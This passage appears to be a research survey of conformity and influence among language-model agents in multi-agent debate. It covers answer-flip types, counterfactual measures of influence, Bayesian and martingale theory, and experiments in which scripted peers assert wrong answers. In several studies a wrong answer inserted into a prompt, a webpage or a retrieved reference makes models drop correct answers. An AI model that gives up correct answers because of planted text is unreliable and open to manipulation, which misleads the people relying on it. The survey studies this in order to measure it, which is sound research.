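# Tracing influence among language-model agents in group deliberation: conformity, answer changes and who caused them

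## What it means for one agent to change another's mind

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of one model, answer a question separately, read one another's responses, and answer again. Each works as an agent, meaning a running instance of a model with its own instructions and message history. Some agents change their answers along the way, and by the end they often agree.

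Agreement among agents after a debate is weaker evidence than agreement among witnesses who haven't compared stories, because debating agents share their answers by design. Batra, Thukral and colleagues argue in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) that three matching answers after a debate can be three pieces of evidence, or one decision that the other agents copied. Telling which requires knowing why each agent changed its answer, and the debate transcript is a poor guide to that.

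### The debate procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form of debate that many later studies copy with small changes.

1. Every agent receives the same question and writes an answer with its reasoning. No agent sees another's work at this stage.
2. A program copies the other agents' responses into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
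3. Each agent writes a new response in the light of its peers' responses and its own earlier one. All agents do this at the same time, so each reads what the others wrote in the previous round.
4. The program repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The program counts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the group's answer.

Du and colleagues found that their agents almost always converged on one answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) and *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describe versions of debate with an explicit closing vote. In Du and colleagues' original study, three agents debating for two rounds got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that never read one another's answers. Later results are less favorable to debate. Wynn and colleagues tested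 ten groups of models on common-sense questions, and every group scored lower after debating than it would have with a simple vote on its first answers.

Tracing influence depends on details of the procedure. Wynn and colleagues, using a prompt adapted from Du and colleagues, describe the peers' responses as "additional advice" and ask for "an updated answer", so an agent that changes its answer may simply be complying. When the responses are too long to fit, another model call summarizes them, and the agent reads a paraphrase instead of what its peers wrote. Designs also differ in which responses each agent reads. Choi and colleagues compare full exchange with a sparse version, in which each agent reads only some of the others' responses, and a centralized one, in which a single agent combines all the responses.

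For any one message, the sender is the agent that wrote it and the receiver is the agent that reads it and may then change its answer. An answer flip is any such change between one round and the next, whatever caused it. Where a question has a known correct answer, flips come in three types:

- C→W, from a correct answer to a wrong one;
- W→C, from a wrong answer to the correct one;
- W→W, from one wrong answer to another.

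When an agent switches to an answer that a peer already held, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the switch harmful adoption if it goes from correct to wrong (C→W) and beneficial adoption if it goes from wrong to correct (W→C) in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. A switch from one wrong answer to another (W→W) doesn't change accuracy.

A problem that Du and colleagues print in full shows two of the types in a row. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 1 counted 225 gems and Agent 2 counted 595, the correct total. After reading Agent 2's working, Agent 1 changed its answer to 560, a W→W flip to a number nobody else had proposed. One round later it answered 595. Only that last change is an adoption. A study that compared only first and final answers would have missed the change to 560.

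### What counts as a mind

"Changing its mind" is a loose phrase when applied to a language model, so researchers tie it to things they can measure, such as the answer an agent gives or the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. For some models, they can read these probabilities directly. Choi and colleagues treat an agent's belief as a set of weights over the options and its answer as a random draw from them. An agent that gives B a probability of 60% and A a probability of 40% will answer A in two runs out of five on average, so its answer can change between rounds while its belief stays the same. In simulations of persuasion, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks belief as one number between 0 and 1 for each agent in each round.

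None of these measures implies a lasting conviction. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, describes such readings as responses to a context, "not lasting beliefs", and also shows why stated agreement is a bad substitute for them. Qian had committees of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions, with instructions that set a friendly, neutral or hostile tone for each turn. Under friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement with their peers in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the committee. Under hostile ones the range was 9.5% to 19.3%. Yet in every kind of committee, agents ended on the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. An agent that writes "I agree" may not have moved, and one that objects may be about to. (Opinion questions have no answer key, so the three flip types do not apply to them.)

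### Conformity, in people and in models

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from social psychology, particularly the work of Solomon Asch. In 1951 Asch seated one real subject with seven actors in each group and asked everyone in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 trials, all the actors named the same wrong line before the subject answered. About 32% of the subjects' answers on those trials matched the actors'. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents human nature, emphasizes the roughly 68% of answers that stayed independent. Asch's result has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line task with five actors per group and found an error rate of 33%. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, with an average of 25%.

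Asch also had people do the task with no group present, and they erred on fewer than 1% of the critical trials, so almost all of the 32% was due to the group. The baseline for language models is less clean. In the main experiment of Hao and colleagues, agents changed their answers in 37% of cases when asked to reconsider with no peers present. A count of agents that moved toward their peers will therefore include many that would have moved anyway. Conformity in a debate has to mean movement to an answer that peers hold, beyond what the same agent does in a no-peer control, which is a matched run where it answers again without seeing any peer's response.

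Asch's actors were wrong on every critical trial, so going along with them was always an error. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapts this design to language models and also keeps the peers wrong. It counts a case as conformity only when the model drops the answer it gave alone for the wrong one its peers share. In an ordinary debate, however, the peers may be right, and moving toward them may be sensible.

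In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence that lead people to go along with a group. A person under informational influence treats what others say as evidence about the facts, while a person under normative influence wants to agree with the group, or at least to avoid standing out, and may privately think it is mistaken. Asch's studies show signs of both. Subjects conformed less when they could write their answers down instead of saying them aloud, which suggests a wish to fit in. They conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart, which suggests they were using the others' answers as information. Franzen and Mader found that paying for correct answers reduced conformity but did not eliminate it, with the error rate falling from 33% to 25%.

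The distinction applies only partly to language models, since we need not assume that a model wants to be liked. The nearest counterpart is a trained habit of agreeing. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable" and guessed that training on human feedback might be the reason. Hao and colleagues look for a parallel by showing an agent either its peers' answers alone or the answers with their reasoning. This contrast is useful but does not fully match Deutsch and Gerard's distinction, because an answer alone is also evidence when it comes from a peer that is usually right.

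### Influence as a difference between two runs

Suppose an agent answers B after reading a message. The message's influence, in this sense, is a counterfactual quantity, the difference between that answer and the one the agent would have given without the message. We can't observe the second answer in a person who has already read the message, but we can run a language model again on the same input with one thing changed. This is the main reason the question of influence is tractable for agents.

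Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, set the comparison up explicitly. They hold the question, the earlier conversation and the receiving model fixed. In one run the receiver reads the original message, and in the reference run it reads the same prompt with the message removed or its tokens shuffled. For a given answer, the effect of the message is the receiver's score for that answer in the first run minus its score in the reference run. In terms of probability:

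influence on answer B = P(receiver answers B, with the message) − P(receiver answers B, without it)

If a message raises the probability of B from 0.45 to 0.75 on a two-option question, its influence is 0.30 and the receiver's preferred answer flips from A to B. A message that raises B from 0.10 to 0.40 also has an influence of 0.30, but the receiver still prefers A. Meng and colleagues use logarithms of probabilities as their scores, which gives the second message a larger effect than the first (about 1.39 against 0.51). Studies that count flips can therefore rank the same two messages differently from studies that measure scores. Because a model's answers also vary from run to run, a different answer in a single rerun is weak evidence, and the comparison needs probabilities or many repetitions.

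An influence graph shows these differences together. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from each sender to each receiver has a weight for how much the sender influenced the receiver, either in one debate or on average over many. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this graph from a plan of who reads whom. An agent can be influenced directly only by senders it has read, but it may read a sender without being influenced.

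Some influence graphs are built from formulas or similarity scores rather than counterfactual differences. Liu and colleagues calculate their weights from how much each agent reads of each sender, how central the sender is in the network, and how concentrated the reader's attention is. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) uses cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, averaged over rounds. Such weights may well track influence, but they can also be high when two agents would have ended up alike without reading each other.

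### One debate with four explanations

In the smallest case that shows the difficulty, three agents answer a multiple-choice question. Agent 1 says A, and Agents 2 and 3 say B. After one round of exchange, all three say B.

Agent 1's switch from A to B is a C→W flip if A was correct, W→C if B was correct, and W→W if the answer was some third option. We can't determine which from the group's vote, because B won two to one before the exchange and three to zero after it. An answer key would identify the type of flip but not its cause, and at least four explanations fit the transcript equally well.

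Agent 1 might have changed its answer without any influence from the others. It may have been nearly undecided at first, so that being asked for an updated answer was enough to change it. It might have followed the majority, two against one, regardless of anyone's reasons. It might have followed one argument, say Agent 2's, in which case Agent 3 contributed nothing. Or it might have been swayed by repetition, rather than by the number of votes or the quality of the reasoning, since Agents 2 and 3 may be copies of the same model that wrote nearly the same sentences.

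These explanations predict different answers from Agent 1 when it is rerun with altered input. The table lists the predictions for an idealized version of each explanation.

| What Agent 1 reads in the rerun | Would have changed anyway | Followed the count | Followed Agent 2's argument | Followed repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peer messages | B | A | A | A |
| Both peers' answers, without reasons | B | B | A | A |
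| Agent 2's message only | B | A | B | A |
| Both messages, with Agent 3's reworded | B | B | B | A |

Real agents will seldom fit one column. An agent may give some weight to the count and some to the argument. Either of two messages might also have been enough alone to change its answer, so removing just one changes nothing and its sender seems to have had no influence. Still, the original transcript is the same in all four columns, so they can't be told apart by reading it closely.

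Agent 1's own account doesn't help much either. As Batra and colleagues note, the reasoning a model writes need not describe the computation that produced its answer. These accounts can also be odd. In the second round of the gem problem, Agent 2, which had answered 595 from the start, wrote that it agreed with "the second agent", whose total was Agent 2's own. Occasionally the answers alone rule out an explanation. Du and colleagues show another debate in which three agents first answered A, C and D, then all chose D, the correct answer. Each option started with one vote, so the agents had no majority to follow. They could have converged because of an argument for D or because they reconsidered the problem.

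A case like this raises two questions. The first is what caused Agent 1 to change its answer: Agent 2, Agent 3, the two together, or only the invitation to think again. The second is whether the influence was correction or manipulation. Correction moves an agent to a better-supported answer by giving it sound reasons or true evidence. Manipulation is influence meant to move an agent by false claims, pressure or other means that have no bearing on whether the answer is true. Whether the new answer is correct does not settle the second question, because Agent 2 may have argued honestly for B when B was wrong, or bullied Agent 1 into B when B was right. An arrow representing Agent 2's influence on Agent 1 could have the same weight in both cases.

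## How far an agent should move: theory

In the three-agent debate above, Agent 1 switched from A to B after both its peers had said B. Whether it should have switched depends on the evidence, and in simple cases we can calculate the answer.

Suppose a question has four options, each equally likely to be correct before anyone answers. Each agent picks the correct option with probability 0.7 and each of the three wrong ones with probability 0.1. The errors are independent, meaning that once we know the correct answer, one agent's mistake doesn't help us predict another's. Agent 1 has all this information, and its only goal is to answer correctly.

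An agent is seven times as likely to say B if B is correct (0.7) as if A is correct (0.1). Each independent answer therefore multiplies the odds of the option it names over any other option by seven. Agent 1's answer of A and one peer's answer of B cancel out, leaving A and B tied at about 0.44 each. If a second peer independently says B, the odds for B, A, C and D become 49 to 7 to 1 to 1. The probability of B rises to 49/58, or about 0.84, so Agent 1 should switch to B.

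Suppose Agent 3 instead copies Agent 2's answer without looking at the question. Once Agent 2 has said B, Agent 3 will say B whichever option is correct, so its answer adds no evidence and the evidence is tied again. The answers are the same as before, but Agent 1 no longer has a reason to prefer B. The table adds some intermediate cases.

| What Agent 1 knows about the peers who say B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
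|---|---|---|
| One peer, right 70% of the time | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Two independent peers, each right 70% of the time | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Two peers, the second a copy of the first | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Two peers, the second copying half the time | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Two independent peers, each right 40% of the time | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Two independent peers, with B a popular mistake | 0.52 | 0.46 |

In the last row, agents choose B 28% of the time when it is wrong and each other wrong option only 1% of the time. Two votes for B are then slightly weaker evidence than Agent 1's single vote for A, although all three agents are equally accurate. How far an agent should move therefore depends on how reliable and independent its peers are and which mistakes they tend to make. When the peers' answers are good evidence, refusing to conform can be an error.

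Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Hao and colleagues note that when they say their agents answer independently, they mean only that the agents do not communicate. Copies of one model can still make the same mistake. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on a vote's error in which N agents whose answers have correlation ρ count as only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7.

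### Informational cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how rational people can also lose their independence and settle on the same wrong choice. In its simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt a practice that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p > 1/2, and sees what everyone earlier chose but not their signals.

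1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second can work out the first person's signal from the choice. If the second person's signal agrees with it, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and they toss a coin.
3. If the first two both adopted, the third should adopt even with a signal against it, because the two adoptions outweigh one signal. (If the first two split, the third is back in the first person's position.)
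4. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted regardless and learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and adopts too, as does everyone afterwards.

An informational cascade starts when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own signal. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is about 25% under the model's formula, only a little better than the 30% error rate of someone who ignores everybody else. If people could pool 25 such signals and follow the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

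People in this model can all make the same choice without wanting to fit in, so their agreement is not evidence of a taste for conformity. It is also weak evidence about the practice they adopt, since twenty people who agree may be relying on only two signals. In that case, the first two people determine what the rest do, and the third has no influence on the fourth. Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that cascades are fragile, because a small amount of new public information can outweigh the little evidence behind them. If people could see earlier signals as well as earlier choices, a long enough series of opposing signals would reverse a wrong cascade.

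The usual form of debate has some protection against this because all the agents answer before reading anyone else's answer, and with full exchange each agent then sees every first answer. A strict cascade needs agents that answer in turn, a protocol that Choi and colleagues mention but leave for future work. Later rounds can still lead to a related mistake. Second-round answers partly repeat the first-round answers their senders read, so an agent that treats them as new evidence counts those first answers twice. Reading a peer's reasoning is closer to seeing its signal, provided the reasoning actually led to the answer.

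### Why debate might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues proved that if agents simply add up the answers they read, then under certain conditions an agent's expected probability of giving the correct answer stays the same from round to round. Such a quantity is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but whose expected value after the next bet is what the gambler has now.

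In this model, an agent's belief is a set of weights that work like remembered votes, and the probability of an answer is its share of the total weight. Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights as parameters, then draws its answer from those probabilities. After each round, it adds one unit of weight for every answer it has read, including its own.

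The proof takes one line of algebra. Let S be the agent's total weight and p the share on the correct answer, so that the correct answer has weight pS. The agent reads n answers. If the agents who wrote them have an average probability p of being correct, then np of the answers will be correct in expectation, and

expected new share = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

Suppose an agent has a total weight of 10, with 6 on the correct answer, and reads five answers. On average three of them are correct, so the new share is 9/15, still 0.6. In one debate all five might be correct, which raises the share to 0.73, or all five might be wrong, which lowers it to 0.40. Individual debates therefore change beliefs, but the gains and losses balance on average. Choi and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same color.

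The argument needs to justify equating an agent's probability of being correct with the average among the agents it reads, including itself. The two are equal when all agents start out identical and everyone reads everyone, but they can differ in a sparse network. Choi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a line, where each end agent reads only itself and the middle one. All start at 0.5, and only Agent 1 happens to answer correctly. After one update, their probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The middle agent reads all three, whose average is 0.38, so its probability should now drift down from 0.40.

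The model also assumes that every answer adds the same weight, whoever gave it and however good the argument, so it cannot show which sender was persuasive. To make the update Bayesian, it further assumes that an agent treats its peers' answers as draws from its own distribution of answers. The agent is then learning what agents like itself tend to say. In the four-option example, by contrast, Agent 1 treated answers as evidence about the truth, and that does produce a drift. An agent in that example assigns the correct option an average probability of 0.52 when it has seen only its own answer, and 0.65 after it reads one independent peer's answer.

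Ideal Bayesian agents also obey a martingale, but it differs from the one in Choi and colleagues' result. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains that if such an agent could tell in advance which way its next update would go, it should already have moved that way. For example, Agent 1 has answered A and is 70% sure of it. Its confidence will rise to 94% if a peer agrees and fall to 44% if not, and weighted by how likely each is, these average 70%. Agent 1 can't predict which way it will move, but an observer with the answer key can. Under Choi and colleagues' result, even this observer should expect no movement toward the truth. Real models don't reliably satisfy the Bayesian version either. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which modern language models violated it.

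### From the martingale to the vote

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the benefit of debate. Five independent agents like those in the four-option example, each right 70% of the time, pick the correct answer by vote about 91% of the time. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks by voting on their first answers, compared with 73.8% for the best debate variant and 72.1% for a single agent. For Llama3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4% for voting, 69.9% for the best debate variant and 62.0% for a single agent.

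However, the theorem does not fully support the conclusion, because it concerns each agent's average accuracy, and a vote also depends on how that accuracy varies between debates. Take three agents and two options, with starting weights so small that each agent adopts the shares it observes. If each agent begins with a 60% chance of being correct, a vote on the first answers is right 65% of the time, and a vote after one exchange is right 61% of the time. If each begins at 40%, the vote's accuracy rises from 35% to 39%. Average individual accuracy stays the same in both cases. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a proof that debate cannot beat majority voting in expectation, which is more than the theorem establishes.

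The evidence for the martingale itself is mixed. Choi and colleagues report the agents' mean accuracy over five rounds and call the curves "essentially flat". That description fits Qwen's results on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, where accuracy goes from 79.0% to 78.7%, but it hardly fits formal logic, where accuracy falls from 49.4% to 40.5%. The reported values start at round 1, while the paper's notation uses round 0 for the answers given before any exchange. If the numbering is the same, the curves leave out the effect of the first exchange. The largest change may have happened then, because a single Qwen agent got 81.4% on arithmetic in separate runs, compared with a mean of 54.0% at round 1.

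A more direct check was to rerun the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same point. The average accuracy was within about two percentage points of the previous round's. But these are averages over many questions, and debate could help on half of them, hurt on the other half, and leave average accuracy unchanged.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Most later theory keeps the model and gives agents some way of telling good answers from bad. Liu, Chen and colleagues add a "private critique", extra weight that an agent assigns after examining the arguments itself. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with a total weight of 10 and a share of 0.6 on the correct answer, also has one unit of critique to distribute. If it puts 0.9 of that unit on the correct answer, its expected share rises from 0.600 to 0.619. If it puts only 0.3 there, the share falls to 0.581. The expected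 share rises only when the critique favors the correct answer more than the agent's existing belief does. Even a consistently good critique has less effect each round, because the total weight keeps growing. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar material, so their answers become more correlated and the final vote helps less. Together, these effects would explain why debates often improve early and then stall or decline.

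Zhu and colleagues relax equal weighting by giving confident answers more weight. If confidence tracks correctness, beliefs drift toward the correct answer. This condition is hard to meet because language models often sound sure when they are wrong. The researchers therefore train agents to state calibrated confidence and to use their peers' stated confidence. They also select a more varied set of first answers, which raises the chance that someone proposes the correct one but does not push later updates toward or away from it.

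Choi and colleagues tried two cruder rules for unequal weighting. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority's. Under the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. The added conformity improved Qwen's average score in debate under both rules, but neither raised it to the score from a vote without debate.

When agents differ in ability, the martingale can hold for the group while failing for each member. For example, if two agents with equal total weights of 10 are correct 90% and 50% of the time, their expected accuracies after one exchange are 87% and 53%. The average is still 70%, but the better agent has become worse. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, saw something similar when pairs of different models looked for errors in text. When the goal was consensus, pairs scored close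 to the average of their two members, and strong agents gave up correct judgments. Choosing the correct member's verdict whenever the two disagreed would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better member's errors.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the martingale as a boundary case and ask when debate can beat a majority vote. Debate gains by recovering correct answers that some agent proposed but the majority rejected, and by finding correct answers nobody had proposed, but it loses by overturning answers the vote had right. In their model, if one agent is correct and four agree on a wrong answer, the evidence for the correct answer must outweigh the wrong answer's three-vote lead, assuming the agents had no prior preference between the two.

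In their tests, debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B did not move answers toward the truth, while Qwen3-4B did better by debating than by voting. Qwen3-4B's accuracy over eight sets of questions averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with a vote over 20 samples. Most of that gap comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, the averages are 78.3% for debate and 77.5% for voting.

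*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can outperform a majority vote. They model debate as inference about underlying concepts and assume that a correct answer is present at the start. The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of agent.

### What has to be measured

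We cannot tell from this theory which kind of agent a given model is. Even the reliability figure is hard to supply, because a model's overall accuracy is the wrong number to use. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, a single GPT-4o agent was right on 75.1% of all questions. On the questions where the five agents disagreed, their first answers were right only 36.9% of the time. Those are the questions where an agent has to decide whether to move, so one that trusted its peers at the overall rate would move too readily.

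The same experiment shows that copies of a model can be far from independent. If the five agents had each been right 75% of the time with independent errors, a vote would have been right on roughly 90% or more of the questions. The actual vote was right on 76.2%, barely better than one agent alone, because the agents mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions.

Researchers also have to estimate responsiveness, or how much an agent moves for given evidence, from experiments or from opinion-dynamics models fitted to recorded debates. Hao and colleagues used the answer key to construct sets of four peer answers with a chosen number correct. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct answer against a three-to-one majority helped only a little, and accuracy rose most when a second correct answer removed that majority.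 An agent that weighed its peers as independent evidence could produce such a jump, but so could one that followed the larger number without considering where the votes came from.

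## Experiments with scripted peers

Hao and colleagues could vary how many correct peers GPT-4o saw because they chose the peers' answers themselves. Many studies of conformity rely on this kind of control. The researchers script the peers, much as Asch scripted his actors, and only one real model takes part. A typical trial has three steps:

1. The model answers a question alone.
2. The researcher adds a few lines to the prompt and presents them as other participants' answers. Usually they all name the same wrong option.
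3. The model answers the question again.

Because the peers are scripted, the researcher knows exactly what the model read between its two answers, and the model's replies can't affect what the peers say. This removes much of the ambiguity of a live debate. The main difficulty is choosing what to compare the second answer with.

### BenchForm

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark of this kind, built from 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. In its basic test, the model answers last, after six scripted agents have all given the same answer. The baseline is the model's answers to the same questions in a separate run without peers.

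When the six agents were wrong, GPT-4o missed 24.4% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Among the other large models, this share ranged from 10.0% for Llama3.1-405B to 39.7% for Gemma2-27B. For the much smaller Qwen2-7B, it was 95.3%. When the agents were right, Qwen2-7B corrected 98.7% of its mistakes, so it seems to have followed them almost regardless of whether they were right.

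Weng and colleagues call the share of lost answers a conformity rate. This measure is looser than one that counts only changes beyond those in a no-peer control, because it does not subtract the answers a model would have lost anyway. The comparison also cannot show what in the peers' messages moved the model.

### A wrong answer with no speaker

A line such as "Person 1: The answer is B" names a speaker and puts the answer B into the prompt, so either could cause the model to switch to B. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two effects by deleting the speaker and keeping the answer.

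The researchers tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions from seven datasets covering science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and logic. For each question, they read the probability the model gave to each option and counted the most probable one as its answer. They then inserted six lines asserting a wrong option, usually the wrong option with the highest probability, and read the probabilities again. They did not sample answers at random, so any change came from the added text.

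The second column of the table gives the share of correct answers that the models abandoned. The third gives the share of wrong answers that the models corrected in trials where the inserted lines asserted the correct answer. The first two rows are baselines whose text asserts no answer.

| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
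| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| "The answer is X", with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The same from numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named people in conversation | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

A study that compared the numbered people only with the request to double-check would credit peer pressure with 47 percentage points of harmful revision. Yet the same wrong answer did more damage with nobody's name on it, and attributing it to six people lowered the rate by nine points. To find out what the speaker contributes, we need a different subtraction:

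effect of naming a speaker = revision rate with the speaker − revision rate with the same answer and no speaker

By this measure, the numbered people lowered the rate by 9.1 points and the expert panel raised it by 12.9. The panel raised the rate in all six models, but most of the increase came from the sentence introducing a panel of professors. The word "Expert" alone added only 1.9 points on questions where the model had been less than 90% confident.

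The effect of numbered people varied by model. They raised the rate from 68.6% to 77.8% in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 91.8% to 60.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. A named peer can therefore have an effect of its own in some models that the average across all six does not show.

Every version of the peers' messages still influenced the models a great deal compared with a run where the model reads no answer. The speaker-free control separates the effect of the text from the added effect of attributing it to a speaker. In a debate, an arrow from Agent 2 to Agent 1 can correctly identify the message that influenced Agent 1 even if the same words would have influenced it with no name attached.

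A model might take an unattributed assertion in a prompt to come from the user, whom it may trust more than an anonymous "Person 3". Hu and Qu tried to rule this out by placing the wrong answer in text with no apparent speaker. The models gave up 67.7% of their correct answers when the wrong answer appeared in a corrupted log, 74.8% when it appeared on an unknown webpage and 80.4% when it appeared in a retrieved reference. In a smaller test on two models, describing the source as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%, so the models gave less weight to text presented as meaningless, but still far too much.

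Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence, which would make most of the effect informational rather than normative in Deutsch and Gerard's sense. Normative influence could still occur in other settings. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) designed tasks to separate the two kinds and concluded, in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, that models show the normative kind too.

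### Placebos, correct answers and repetition

Hu and Qu tested whether the models were simply copying the last letter they saw by asserting an option that did not exist, such as E on a question with options A to D. The models then lost 15.2% of their correct answers, between the two baselines, so the larger loss in the original experiment depended on the option being real. Rewording each of the six lines hardly changed the original result (65.9% lost), and asserting a randomly chosen wrong option led to a loss of 60.7%.

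The effect also appeared when two of the models wrote free answers without seeing any options. They lost 75.4% of their correct answers, more than in the main result, but a request to double-check alone made them lose about 49% in this format. The assertion therefore added only 26.5 points, compared with 56.2 in the main experiment. The expert panel added another 2.1 points.

When the inserted lines gave the correct answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their errors if the lines were attributed to no speaker and 78.4% if they were attributed to the expert panel. These rates are close to those for harmful changes, so the models tended to accept whatever answer the lines gave, whether it was right or wrong.

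When a model had answered correctly and the speaker-free text agreed with it, the model switched to a wrong answer 25.7% of the time, more than twice the rate for a plain request to double-check. This result is harder to explain. The six lines of confirmation evidently led models to change some answers without persuading them of the option the text asserted. Because Hu and Qu count any wrong second answer as a harmful revision, some of the flips in the main experiment may be of this kind. Most were probably real adoptions of the pushed option, since its probability rose by an average of 0.79 when a model abandoned a correct answer.

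A further test, using two models and two datasets, compared repeating a line with adding speakers. In one version, the same unattributed line appeared one, two, three or six times. In the other, each line came from a different named person.

| Share of correct answers lost | One line | Two lines | Three lines | Six lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line repeated, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
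| Each line from a different person | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A single unattributed line had a larger effect than any number of named speakers, and repeating the line weakened that effect. This differs slightly from Hu and Qu's conclusion that repeated text can imitate a majority. If the models had counted each repetition as another vote, the rates in the first row should have risen. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines start to look like interference. In any case, the rate that remains without a speaker comes mainly from seeing the answer asserted at all.

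The number of agents that agree is a poor measure of the pressure on a receiver. In the three-agent debate where Agents 2 and 3 both said B, a message from only one of them might have influenced Agent 1 as much as messages from both.

### Whose side the peers are on

The role labels that Hu and Qu tried made little difference, with rates between 55.1% and 63.7% for named people, students and online participants. Labels that divide participants into sides can matter more. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven unanimous, wrong peers and varied only each peer's stated group. Without group labels, the models adopted the peers' answer 13.3% of the time.

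| How the prompt divides participants | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The peers gave the same wrong answers in every condition, so the differences between conditions reflect the labels, and a separate run without speakers isn't needed. Peers labelled as members of a model's own group had slightly more influence, but the increase for model families was not statistically significant. Most of the change came from the models ignoring outsiders. Human outsiders, however, moved the models' answers about as much as peers with no group label did.

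A color assigned by the experimenter is unrelated to which peers are likely to be right, so it should not affect a model's answer if accuracy is the only goal. Agreement from a peer in the same model family should count for less than agreement from an unrelated model, because related models are more likely to share mistakes. If anything, the models gave agreement within their own family more weight.

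In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found no comparable protection when their models had to answer without reasoning first. An ally from the same group as the majority had almost no effect. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, the models adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% with no ally. When the majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group lowered the rate only from 7.6% to 5.2%.

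Weng and colleagues had already found that Qwen2-72B's rate of lost answers rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of six peers disagreed with the wrong majority. A sender can give the correct answer and still make the receiver more likely to choose the wrong one, so we cannot infer the direction of a sender's influence from its answer.

Asking the models to reason step by step cut conformity to unlabeled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and made most of the group effects too small to detect. Conformity also changed with how the peers were described in the prompt, although the models had no way to check the descriptions. In the answer-only test, it rose to 19.6% when the wrong peers were described as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when they were described as not safety-aligned.

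### Plausible and implausible wrong answers

Most of these experiments use small models and ask each question once. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six leading commercial models the same few questions hundreds of times, which gives a distribution of answers before and after the model sees its peers' answers.

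The task was to fill the blank in ten sentences, one of which describes a plain-looking soup that was surprisingly something. Each model first completed each sentence 100 times in its own words. It then chose 100 times among four words, once alone and again after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked a particular word. The participants always picked whichever of two words under comparison the model chose less often when alone. The measure is

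conformity shift = share choosing the participants' word after seeing their answers − share choosing it alone

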